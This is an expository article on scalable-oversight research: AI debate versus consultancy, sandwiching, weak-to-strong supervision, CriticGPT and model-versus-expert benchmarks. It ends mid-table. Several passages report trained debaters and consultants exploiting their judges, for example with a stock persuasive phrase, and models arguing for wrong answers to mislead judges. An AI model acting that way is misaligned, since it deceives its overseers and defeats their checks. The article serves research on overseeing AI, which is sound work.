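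A lack of ability was only one possible explanation for GPT-4's results. Its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest, which may have made it less likely to lie, and the researchers thought they might not have worked hard enough on its prompt. Waiting for a bigger model wouldn't necessarily fix either problem. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael recounts that by February 2024 another team had used suitable prompting to get leading models to debate the same kind of question well. With those models, human judges did better in debate than in consultancy.

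The students who argued dishonestly in the human study may have missed strategies that would have beaten an honest opponent. The experiment took nearly a year, and finding such strategies would take far more practice than people could put in. Michael and colleagues called this limit "all the more reason to start trying to build AI debaters".

### Anthropic's attempt with Claude 2

Anthropic was already testing whether models at the level of Claude 2, its main model at the time, were good enough for research on methods like debate. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes this work, which Ansh Radhakrishnan led.

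In earlier attempts at the company, models had ignored their opponents' arguments and lost coherence over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan's team simplified the format. Each debater wrote one long argument without seeing the other's, trying to anticipate the obvious objections. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, saw the question and both arguments but not the story, and software checked the quotations.

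The team trained the debater by reinforcement learning, rewarding it according to how confident the judge was in its answer. They also trained the judge to predict the correct answers. Training the debater, combined with generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing, raised its rating by about 100 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to beating the untrained version about 64% of the time. On 500 questions held back from training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%.

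The figures compare the judge at different stages of its own training, averaged over debaters of varying strength, so they don't show that better debaters made the judge more accurate. When the team looked at debater strength separately, they found no strong effect on accuracy. The update attributes this mainly to the limited ability of current models.

A version of the judge trained on the same questions without any arguments got about 67% right, while the human judges' guesses before a debate were close to even. The arguments therefore added about six percentage points to the judge's accuracy at first and eleven by the end. That is a real improvement, since training without arguments didn't help at all on new questions.

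The experiment also exposed a fault in the training method. When the team trained only the debater, the debater learned a stock phrase that swayed the judge. It said the correct answer might seem right at first glance, then claimed the wrong one had better support. Training the judge at the same time stopped this. Researchers would want to know about this problem before training a more capable debater, and they didn't need a better model to find it.

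### A harder test than the models could take

By the end of 2023, the NYU group had a method that worked fairly well on short stories and wanted a harder test. Bowman explained that in a long enough debate about a story, the debaters end up quoting all of it, and the judge can then read it and ignore them. The stories were also available online, so judges couldn't use the internet. He wanted questions that careful judges would still need the debaters to answer, even with plenty of time and every ordinary resource.

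David Rein and colleagues at NYU built a set of such questions, called GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A). People with PhD-level training in biology, chemistry or physics wrote multiple-choice questions in their own fields. The researchers checked that another specialist in the same subfield could answer them and that a scientist from a different field usually couldn't, even after half an hour or more with Google. One question describes a chemical reaction that produces a bright yellow compound and asks how many distinct forms the final product has. Bowman guessed that many papers about the compounds wouldn't mention the colour. The best questions relied on practical knowledge like this, which specialists pick up but rarely write down.

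GPQA supplied two parts of a sandwiching experiment, overseers who couldn't answer the questions and experts who could, but there was still no suitable model. According to Bowman's slides, GPT-4 with search scored 39%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Bowman concluded in the slides that full demonstrations with AI debaters would "need to wait for better LLMs". He expected suitable models before long, and OpenAI's o1 outscored the experts on these questions in September 2024.

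### A debater that doesn't know the answer

Suppose two copies of GPT-4 argue about the yellow compound in front of a historian. If neither knows the chemistry, the one assigned the correct answer has no better reasons than its opponent and can't point out its opponent's mistakes. The historian can only choose the more persuasive argument. If the historian does no better than chance, that isn't evidence about whether debate would work between two chemists.

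GPT-4's 39% score gives a rough idea of how little such an experiment could reveal. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest, it knew about 19% of the answers. Suppose debate works perfectly, so that a judge is always right when the debaters know the answer and guesses otherwise. With two options, the judge would be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% from guessing alone. A study with 154 debates in each condition, as many as Michael and colleagues had in their largest condition, would miss a difference that small more often than not. This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because a model may see what is wrong with a bad answer even when it can't find the right one. But a study of that size could still easily have missed the benefit of a perfect method.

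Debate can also fail when the debaters know the answer. In the NYU experiment, GPT-4 could read the whole story but argued badly. In a later experiment, Elasky and Nakasako used GPT-5-mini as the debater and the weaker GPT-5-nano as the judge. On one set of programming problems, the first debater's solution was correct in 82% of rounds, but debate didn't meaningfully improve the judge's verdicts compared with consultancy.

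Researchers who use this argument after an experiment fails risk blaming every failure on the model and none on the method. That risk remains with better models. In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggested that its mixed results with AI judges might partly reflect too small a gap in ability between debaters and judges. That may well be right, but testing it requires measuring the debaters' ability separately from the outcome of the debate.

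*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared debate with consultancy in May 2026, using five pairs of models. In debate, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic of the same strength said whether the solution was right, and a weaker judge decided. Debate beat consultancy with three of the pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken.

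The debater's general advantage over the judge was a poor predictor of success. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the stronger model could solve 65% of the problems and the judge 52%. In one of the successful pairs, the figures were closer, at 74% and 65%. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always occurred together, so the study can't show which mattered more. But it suggests that the minimum depends on the judge and the task as well as on the debater. Researchers can run a small test beforehand to check whether they have reached it, which is more useful than waiting for models to improve in general.

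### Which experiments could go ahead

If the argument for waiting is right, we can't draw conclusions about debate from GPT-4's performance on GPQA in 2023, or from any other test in which the debaters mostly don't know the answers. Successes are also weaker evidence, because judges in consultancy detected GPT-4's lies far more often than people's.

The argument for waiting doesn't apply to experiments with human debaters, who can know the answer and argue well however capable the models are. Researchers could also use models on easier questions, or give the debaters a text and hide it from the judge, as Anthropic did. They could study how judges become overconfident or stop too soon. Writing GPQA didn't need a capable model either, and having it ready meant that nobody had to start collecting questions once capable models arrived.

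A failed experiment with a weak model may be useful later. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that more capable models wrote more helpful criticism, a trend they could see only because they had tested weaker models too. A single null result on GPQA would be weak evidence about debate, but as the first in a series it could help researchers see when debate starts to work.

### Waiting for large models or building them

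Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) had already stated that two oversight methods, debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns partly from AI feedback based on written principles, "can only work on large models". It added that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human level. In his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (December 2023), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, similarly told the US Senate that work with the most advanced models had consistently been essential for developing new ways to reduce risk.

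Anthropic used this as a reason to build large models itself, whereas Bowman proposed in his slides only to wait for them. A company that sells such models has an obvious interest in concluding that it should build them. Anthropic acknowledged a difficult trade-off, because safety research that depends on advanced models could speed up the release of dangerous ones. It said it had tried one compromise with the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022. It used the model for safety research and delayed its release until the gap with publicly available models had narrowed.

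Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, was "deeply, deeply skeptical" that good alignment work needs exactly the best models available. In *AI #30*, from September 2023, he questioned why whatever model happened to be best at the time should be both necessary and sufficient. The argument about debaters supports only a weaker claim, that the experiment needs a model that knows the answers and can argue for them. Researchers can lower that requirement by choosing easier questions. Once some model meets it for a given set of questions, they can run the experiment on that model even after better ones come out.

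## Creating the gap artificially instead of waiting

Researchers can run oversight experiments before models are ready for hard questions by choosing easier questions or by making the overseer weaker. Hiding information from the overseer, or using a small model as the overseer, can create a gap on almost any task with known answers. Bowman and colleagues did a mild version of this in 2022, when they gave people five minutes with a story that took at least 15 minutes to read. Between December 2023 and September 2024, four studies based their whole design on artificial gaps.

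### Replacing the person with a small model

In July 2022, while visiting Anthropic, Samuel Bowman proposed replacing the non-expert person with a weaker language model, an approach he called artificial sandwiching. Several people had asked him whether this would speed up the experiments he was planning, and he often struggled to give a decisive reason against it. An experiment with people usually took several weeks to set up, and each question took a participant at least tens of minutes. With two models, a team with a working setup could test a new idea in a few hours. For example, a small chatbot could judge a debate between two larger ones, or a model that could only read short texts could cross-examine one that had read a long document.

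Bowman saw that researchers would lose practice at working with human overseers and the chance to see the particular ways in which a model's behaviour departs from what people want. His more basic objection was that a difference in ability isn't misalignment. If the larger model is doing its best to help, the smaller one should just copy its answers, which takes no oversight. Experimenters therefore have to give the smaller model a reason to distrust the larger one. Debate already provides one, because the stronger model argues for both answers, so the judge can't just copy it. But relying on debate limits the experiments to methods in which models argue against each other.

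One commenter suggested adding faults to a strong chess program, such as moves that look harmless to a weak player but lose the game, and testing whether a weak program could still learn from it. Bowman wasn't sure that learning from an unreliable source was a problem specific to alignment. Another commenter thought debate left out the most interesting part of sandwiching, which is getting the capable model to understand what the overseer wants.

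A model told to defend a wrong answer may also be a poor substitute for one with its own reasons to deceive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when defending positions that matched their own beliefs, though arguing the opposite side could lead them to write more elaborate arguments. Experiments with assigned answers may therefore make honesty look stronger than it would be against a model misleading the judge for its own reasons.

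### Hiding the story from the judge

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) created a gap in information alone. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science fiction story from QuALITY and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge, either a person or another model, saw the question and the arguments but not the story, as in the NYU experiment with student debaters. Software marked which quotations were genuine. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words.

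| What the judge had | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Full story | not tested | 92.5% |

The model judge recovered about 62% of the gap between guessing and reading the story, or (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48). The 21 human judges did better with debate than with consultancy, whether they could question the models or only read a finished transcript. Asking questions did not make them more accurate, although Michael's team had thought that questions helped produce its good result in 2023.

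Khan and colleagues also measured how judges' accuracy changed as debaters became more persuasive. They made debaters more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model without the story found most convincing. This method needs no answer key, so developers could also use it on questions that nobody can answer. The team built 20 debaters of varying skill from four models and ran a tournament. As debaters became more persuasive, they improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones, so judges became more accurate. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive. Michael and colleagues had suggested both trends, but they could compare only two kinds of debater, students and GPT-4. By varying skill within one generation of models, Khan's team could look for a trend without waiting for the next generation.

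Hiding the story from the judge preserves an important part of the real problem, because the judge can't check an answer alone and depends on parties who may leave out evidence against their position. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly.

But the judge mainly needs facts from the debaters, and can understand those facts once they appear. When Khan and colleagues restricted debaters to only quotations or only arguments, a GPT-4-Turbo judge did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, since anything debaters wrote beyond quotations gave the liar more room to mislead. Parrish and colleagues had also found in 2022 that quotations helped human judges but added arguments didn't. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story. A model that is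 better than its overseer at mathematics or physics may have no short passage to quote, and the overseer may not be able to follow its reasoning.

### How closely model judges resembled people

Khan's team used both human and model judges, so they could check how well a model stood in for a person. Both did best with debate, worse with consultancy and worst with the question alone. Using models as judges therefore gave the right ranking of the methods, but it overstated the advantage of debate over consultancy, which was 22 points for models and ten for people.

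Human and model judges also made different kinds of mistakes. Models preferred longer arguments, and many of them preferred answers in a particular position. In a quarter of the cases where a GPT-4-Turbo judge changed its verdict after the team swapped the two answers, it was more than 98% confident both times. Models were generally too confident, while people judging debates were not confident enough. When people were at least 75% sure after reading a debate, they were right 94% of the time. Humans and models seemed to find different debaters persuasive.

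This supports Bowman's idea of trying methods on models before trying them on people. The team ran seven smaller experiments with human judges before the main one and collected 6,476 human judgements in all. Comparing 20 debaters that way would have been very slow.

### Weaker judges on nine kinds of question

Khan's team had also tried a gap in ability, with nothing hidden from the judge. GPT-4 debated exam questions in front of Claude 2, a weaker model, and Claude 2 did no better than when it answered alone. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 couldn't weigh the arguments well enough. On questions that are easier to settle than those in QuALITY, debaters often conceded when told to defend the wrong answer, because their developers had trained them to be honest. This makes debate look good, since the judge can pick the side that hasn't conceded.

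Five months later, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested gaps in ability on a much larger scale in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They had Gemini Pro 1.5 debate questions from nine datasets, with itself and three weaker models as judges. Three datasets were extractive, meaning the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see. Five were closed-book, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and the debaters and judge had the same information. One was multimodal and combined text with images.

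Debate beat consultancy on all three types of question. The researchers thought consultancy was easy to beat, so they also wanted to know whether debate beat a judge answering alone. On extractive questions it did, except with the weakest judge, but giving the judge the article worked better still. On closed-book questions, the result depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, closed-book questions |
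|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same as debaters) | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues thought the results from the two middle judges were the most informative, since Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and there was no gap in ability between Gemini Pro 1.5 and the debaters. Debate gave the middle judges a small benefit or none. On the multimodal questions, the only judge that could see images was Gemini Pro 1.5, so that test had no gap in ability either, and debate made no significant difference.

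This design preserves the differences in knowledge and reasoning that hiding text from the judge leaves out. But experimenters can't control the size of the gap, because they have to use existing models, and the judge can ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge. The judges also had more practice answering questions than weighing debates, because developers choose training methods partly by how well models answer questions and rarely train them to judge debates. Kenton's team suspected that this made debate less effective, and suggested training judges for the task.

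A further comparison was more encouraging. In real use, a model would usually argue for the answer it thinks is right, so the researchers looked separately at the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. On closed-book questions, that answer was correct 84% of the time. In consultancy, the judge found the model about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In debate, the judge was much better at noticing when the model was wrong, but also doubted it more often when it was right. If developers used these verdicts as training rewards, consultancy would be more likely than debate to reinforce the model's existing mistakes.

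More persuasive debaters again made judges more accurate, but the effect was smaller than Khan's team had found, and there was little sign of it on closed-book questions. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which models its debates on Kenton's, notes that the earlier studies had tested only a few models.

Kenton and colleagues stressed that they had only prompted finished models and hadn't trained any to debate. The theoretical case for debate applies to debaters trained against a judge until they play as well as they can, and prompted models may fall far short of that. As a rough substitute for training, they generated four versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. This made the debaters more persuasive but didn't clearly help the judge, which they called a mildly negative sign.

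### Training models to win debates

Two months later, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael at New York University added the missing step in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate against copies of itself. The debates again used hidden stories from QuALITY.

The model first learned to imitate transcripts of earlier debates, including those of the NYU students and Khan's GPT-4 debaters. Then, at each turn, it wrote two versions of its speech. The researchers played out the rest of the debate from each version and recorded the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer. They trained the model to favour the version that led to higher confidence. This training didn't use the answer key, so in principle the same procedure would work on questions that nobody can answer.

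The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate. Anthropic had looked for this effect with Claude 2 in 2023 and hadn't clearly found it. Training a consultant the same way made it more convincing but didn't make the judge more accurate.

The two kinds of training also produced different habits. The trained debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before. The trained consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. Debaters that did better with the original judge also did better when GPT-4o was the judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to exploit the original judge.

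To find out why debate worked, Arnesen and colleagues added two comparison conditions:

| | What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant, for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | One consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | One consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | Two debaters who could reply to each other | 77% |

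Seven points of the nine-point difference between single consultancy and debate came from hearing a case for both answers, without any replies. Debates with one turn, in which nobody could reply, gave the same accuracy as debates with two. Proponents of debate had expected it to work because an opponent can expose a lie, but there was little sign of that here. A later study of code and logic problems, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, likewise found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference and that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. Debaters may need to be more capable before their replies matter, or these tasks may not call for replies.

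Unlike the prompted experiments, this one trained the debater against the judge, which gave it a chance to discover the judge's weaknesses. But the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was much more capable than the debater, Llama 3 8B, and was at a disadvantage only in not having the story. A debater more capable than its judge might find tricks that this one couldn't, and the researchers mentioned obfuscated arguments as a possibility. In 2026, other researchers trained debaters on mathematical problems with a judge weaker than the debaters. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

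### Small models as teachers

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in a different way in December 2023. They wanted to know what happens when a strong model learns from a supervisor that is often wrong, so they gave the supervisor no help. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples. They trained one copy of a much larger model on those labels and another on correct answers, and compared the two.

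If the larger model only learned to imitate its teacher, it would be no better than the teacher. Burns and colleagues hoped that it had already learned to do the task during pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of text, and that the labels would only have to indicate which task to do. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest.

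| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | With the best method for that task |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Typically about half when a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4 | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Higher, especially for larger students |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | 10 to 20 points higher |

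On the language questions, the improvement came from rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess, it helped to have the small model teach a medium-sized one, which then taught a larger one. No method worked well on all three tasks.

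Plain training did worst on predicting people's preferences, the task closest to real oversight. For this task, the team used the data OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. They concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without new methods.

Unlike most of the debate experiments, this one trains the strong model and then measures what it has learned, as developers will eventually need to do. It leaves out the overseer's side of the work, because the small model can't ask questions, request evidence or decline to label something it doesn't understand. The experiment also includes no attempt to deceive the small model.

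Burns and colleagues pointed out two other differences from the real problem, both of which could make the results look too good. First, a small model's mistakes may be harder to copy than a person's. The student copied some of its teacher's errors, and when the gap between them was large, it often got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. A superhuman model trained on a great deal of human writing would probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including when they were wrong. It might then learn to give the answer its supervisors expected. The team suggested testing this by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models.

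The other difference is that the strong model's pretraining data may include examples of people doing the task well. Simple science questions, for example, appear all over the internet with correct answers. A few poor labels may be enough to bring out what the model has already learned. Future models may have knowledge that nobody has written down, and that could be harder to draw out. In a small test of this, the team took a model pretrained on unlabeled images and trained it on labels from AlexNet, a much weaker image classifier from 2012. The model still did considerably better than AlexNet.

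Theorists later explained some of the limits. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a student trained on weak labels won't reach the correct answers however much data it gets. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the quality of the teacher and to what the training rewards. It also warns against training the student for too long, which agrees with the overfitting that Burns's team saw. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students with weak teachers and those trained on correct answers, and adds that a teacher's confident mistakes do far more damage when the examples differ from those it learned on.

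### What artificial gaps could not replace

Artificial gaps let researchers try out a method without waiting, but the strength of the models still mattered. Khan's debaters had to find good evidence in a long story, which GPT-4 had done badly for Michael's team only months earlier. Khan and colleagues also advised others to use a judge at least as capable as GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the best models available, because weaker judges gave confusing results. A team with only GPT-3 could have hidden a story from the judge and still learned very little.

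Better models were likely to help most with gaps in reasoning and knowledge. After their experiment with Claude 2 failed, Khan and colleagues wrote that this kind of experiment would be "worth revisiting" once the next generation of models came out, especially on difficult questions such as those in GPQA. By September 2024, Arnesen and colleagues pointed to preliminary evidence that GPT-3.5 could supervise debaters at the level of GPT-4 on factual multiple-choice questions. Waiting was largely the right choice for this kind of experiment, though the early failure also showed that the judge could be the weak point.

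A small model won't necessarily make the same mistakes as a person, and waiting for more capable models won't change that. To study human mistakes, researchers need human overseers, who have been available all along. In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while most model judges had no comparable gain. A team that had tested debate only on model judges might have abandoned a method that works for people.

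A high score under an artificial gap may also fail to carry over to larger models. By April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had returned to the problem Burns's team had set. Their paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Two researchers spent a week adjusting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of chat preferences. Nine AI agents based on Claude then recovered 97% in five days. But when the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspected that the cause was a poor method of drawing out the larger model's knowledge, rather than a basic limit. Transfer had already been uneven on the small models, where one of the two methods they carried over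 from chat to other subjects worked on mathematics but failed on code.

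## When models passed the overseers and then the experts

Researchers can create a gap by hiding a story from the judge or using a small model as the judge, but Cotra's version of sandwiching relies on a gap that already exists. That gap opens when a model passes the overseers and closes when a model passes the experts. Both dates depend on which people took the test and how the researchers ran the model.

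### Exam questions

Models had outscored Mechanical Turk workers on MMLU before Cotra made her proposal. In September 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* reported that GPT-3 scored 43.9%, about nine points more than the workers. UnifiedQA, a smaller model built specifically to answer questions, scored 48.9%.

An experiment with those workers as overseers would have met the definition of sandwiching but been of little use. GPT-3 was wrong more often than it was right. Its accuracy ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, where guessing gives 25%, and its average confidence in a subject differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. If the overseers are instead the more careful people whom Bowman and colleagues recruited, the date when models passed them moves to November 2022. Anthropic's chatbot only tied with them when asked directly,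 but it was clearly ahead in its best condition.

The upper threshold is just as hard to date. *Gemini* (2023) reports that in December 2023 Google's Gemini Ultra became the first model to beat the expert estimate, with 90.04% against 89.8%. For this score, the researchers had the model reason through each question 32 times. They took the most common answer if enough attempts agreed, and otherwise had the model answer directly. When it simply answered after seeing five examples, it scored 83.7%, below GPT-4.

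A lead of 0.24 points is about 34 questions out of some 14,000, and the expert figure is partly an educated guess. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) also cites a finding that the answer key is wrong for 6.5% of the questions. A safer date for models passing the experts is September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported a score of 92.3% for o1-preview, an early version of o1, with one attempt per question.

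Probably no individual could score 89.8%, because the estimate combines top candidates' results from exams in dozens of subjects. The best person in Bowman's study, whom the researchers excluded for doing too well, got 84%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. If the expert must be one person answering questions on every subject, the gap on MMLU lasted only a few months.

### Short stories

On QuALITY, the lower threshold depends on how long people get to read. The baseline models that Pang and colleagues tested in December 2021 reached 55.4%. A year later, people with five minutes per story scored 48.6%, though on a different sample of questions. But those models could only pick an option, not discuss the story or find a quotation, so an overseer would have had nothing to question. Anthropic's chatbot could do both in 2022, which is when the gap between model and overseer became usable.

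The upper threshold has no clear date. In May 2023, *PEARL* reported that GPT-4 scored 84.4% on the full development set, compared with 93.5% for the vote of three people with unlimited time. Some of GPT-4's correct answers depended on the order of the options. On a harder set of 1,000 questions it scored 78.7%, but it answered only 68.7% of them correctly in all four orders tested. The top model score on the leaderboard kept by NYU MLL, a language research group at New York University, is 83.1%, from September 2024. That is about ten points below the three-person vote, though newer models may well do better.

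This matters less for oversight than it would on other tests. Anyone who reads English can become the expert by reading the story for half an hour, and experimenters can restore the gap between expert and overseer by withholding the story from the overseer.

### o1 and the PhD holders

GPQA is the best-documented case of models going from too weak for a testbed to better than the experts. Its 448 questions cover biology, chemistry and physics. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields scored 34% even with full web access, while specialists scored 65%. The specialists' figure rises to 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised.

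GPT-4's 39% in November 2023 was therefore only five points above the lower threshold. An overseer who accepted all its answers would have been wrong on three questions out of five. This is why Bowman wanted to wait for better models.

Ten months later, on 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced that o1 had become the first model to beat human experts on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. The model scored 77.3% with one attempt per question and 78.0% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. The experts, whom OpenAI recruited for the comparison, had PhDs in the relevant fields and scored 69.7%, a figure that *s1* (2025) also uses.

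With one attempt each, o1's lead was about 15 questions, so luck could account for part of it. It was also uneven across subjects:

| Subject | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| Biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| All questions | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |

In biology and chemistry, o1 scored slightly below the experts' overall average. OpenAI's announcement didn't give the experts' scores by subject, the number of experts or how long they had. Chemists may still have been ahead of o1 in chemistry. If so, someone could have run a sandwiching experiment on those questions even after OpenAI announced that o1 had caught up with the experts overall. OpenAI cautioned that the result showed only that o1 was better at some problems a PhD holder would be expected to solve.

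Reports often confuse one subset with another, or one group of people with another. Diamond contains questions that two specialists answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong. That selection raises the original specialists' score and lowers the non-specialists', so neither the 65% nor the 34% applies to Diamond. Yet Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* uses both figures to describe Diamond. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) compares GPT-4's 39% from 2023 with an expert baseline of 70%, which is apparently the score of the people OpenAI recruited a year later.

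The choice of baseline doesn't change the date, because o1 scored higher than all three expert figures, by 3 to 12 points depending on which is used. Later models are clearly ahead. GPT-5.2 scored 92% in December 2025, and *GPQA Diamond*, from the model-testing company Vals AI, lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

### Finding bugs in code

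A few months before releasing o1, OpenAI compared models with the people it was already paying to supervise them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors then reviewed the code, as did ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model the team had trained to write critiques.

The reviewers came from the pool whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, which they could run. Both models still caught far more of the hidden bugs than the reviewers did. Raters who didn't know who had written each review preferred the models' reviews more than 80% of the time. They did so 63% of the time when the mistakes were ones ChatGPT had made by itself.

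CriticGPT had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of planted bug. But ordinary ChatGPT also beat the reviewers, and the contractors who planted the bugs had tried to choose ones that a model critic would sometimes miss. The team thought people did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know a particular programming library or the bug was hard to find.

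These reviewers were OpenAI's actual overseers, so the models had passed the lower threshold. It is unknown whether they had also passed the upper one. McAleese and colleagues thought that people who would outperform the models could surely be found, but didn't test any. Better programmers could therefore have served as the experts in a sandwiching experiment, with the contractors as overseers.

The overseers were still useful, because models invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews produced more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's.

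The team also estimated that an ordinary model would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT. Researchers who only waited for larger models would have reached that level later than those who trained a model to find bugs.

### Doing better than a person and being impossible to check

A reviewer who misses a bug can often recognise it once someone points it out. One piece of code in the CriticGPT study was supposed to open files only from a folder called "safedir". It checked whether the file's location began with that name, so it would also have accepted a folder called "safedir2". A reviewer who would never have thought of this can make such a folder and test whether the code accepts it.

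Human feedback relies on people usually being able to judge an answer faster than they can write a good one. A threshold based on whether models outscore people measures only the ability to produce answers. o1 answered more GPQA questions correctly than the PhD holders OpenAI tested, but that comparison doesn't show how well they could have found a mistake in o1's reasoning. Some of those who chose the wrong option could probably have followed a correct derivation. If o1 had given only the letter of its choice, they would have had no reasoning to check.

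People can also miss errors made by a model that has not reached expert level. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. Where it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer along with the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second contractors saw "flawless" answers without criticism, they rated them that poorly only 6% of the time. The two groups of answers differ somewhat, since the first included only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Still, with help, people could recognise many errors that had been overlooked.

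Such help works best when the model points to something the overseer can test. It works less well when the overseer has to follow a long argument, as OpenAI's physics debates showed, or find out what the model left out. The freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues did no better than they would have by copying GPT-4's answers, a quarter of which were wrong.

McAleese and colleagues concluded that typical people could no longer consistently evaluate models' output without help. They cited the models' performance on PhD-level science questions, but that measures how well models answer questions rather than how well people evaluate the answers. The errors that people overlooked in answers they had rated "flawless" are better evidence for their conclusion.

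Once a model surpasses the experts in a sandwiching experiment, their final check stops working. But people may lose the ability to check the model's answers earlier than that, or much later.

### Diagnosis, business decisions and mathematics in 2026

By late 2026, how models compared with experts depended heavily on the task. In a 2025 preprint, Microsoft's diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. Margondai and colleagues object that Microsoft was assessing its own system on extreme cases, and that the doctors were generalists who could not use a search engine or consult a colleague.

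In the study that Reuters reported in October 2026, the Microsoft tool also did far better than general physicians on complex cases. A specialist might do better than a generalist on a rare disease, so these results don't show that AI has passed the best available doctors.

In diagnosis, too, a doctor can sometimes check an answer they would not have thought of. If the system names a rare disease, the doctor can order a test to confirm it. Checking is harder when no definitive test exists or the patient can't wait for the result.

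The results for business advice were very different. For *EuroExec* (August 2026), Arnal, Denfir and colleagues had 47 experienced professionals write 413 questions based on decisions from their own careers. The questions covered finance, marketing, business and product management in Europe, including local details such as the need to consult a works council in Germany. The professionals also wrote checklists of 5 to 10 things that a good answer should do. Two experts in the field graded every answer without knowing its source. An answer counted as solving the question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on general quality.

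| | Questions solved | Checklist met | General quality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (33 questions) | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 |
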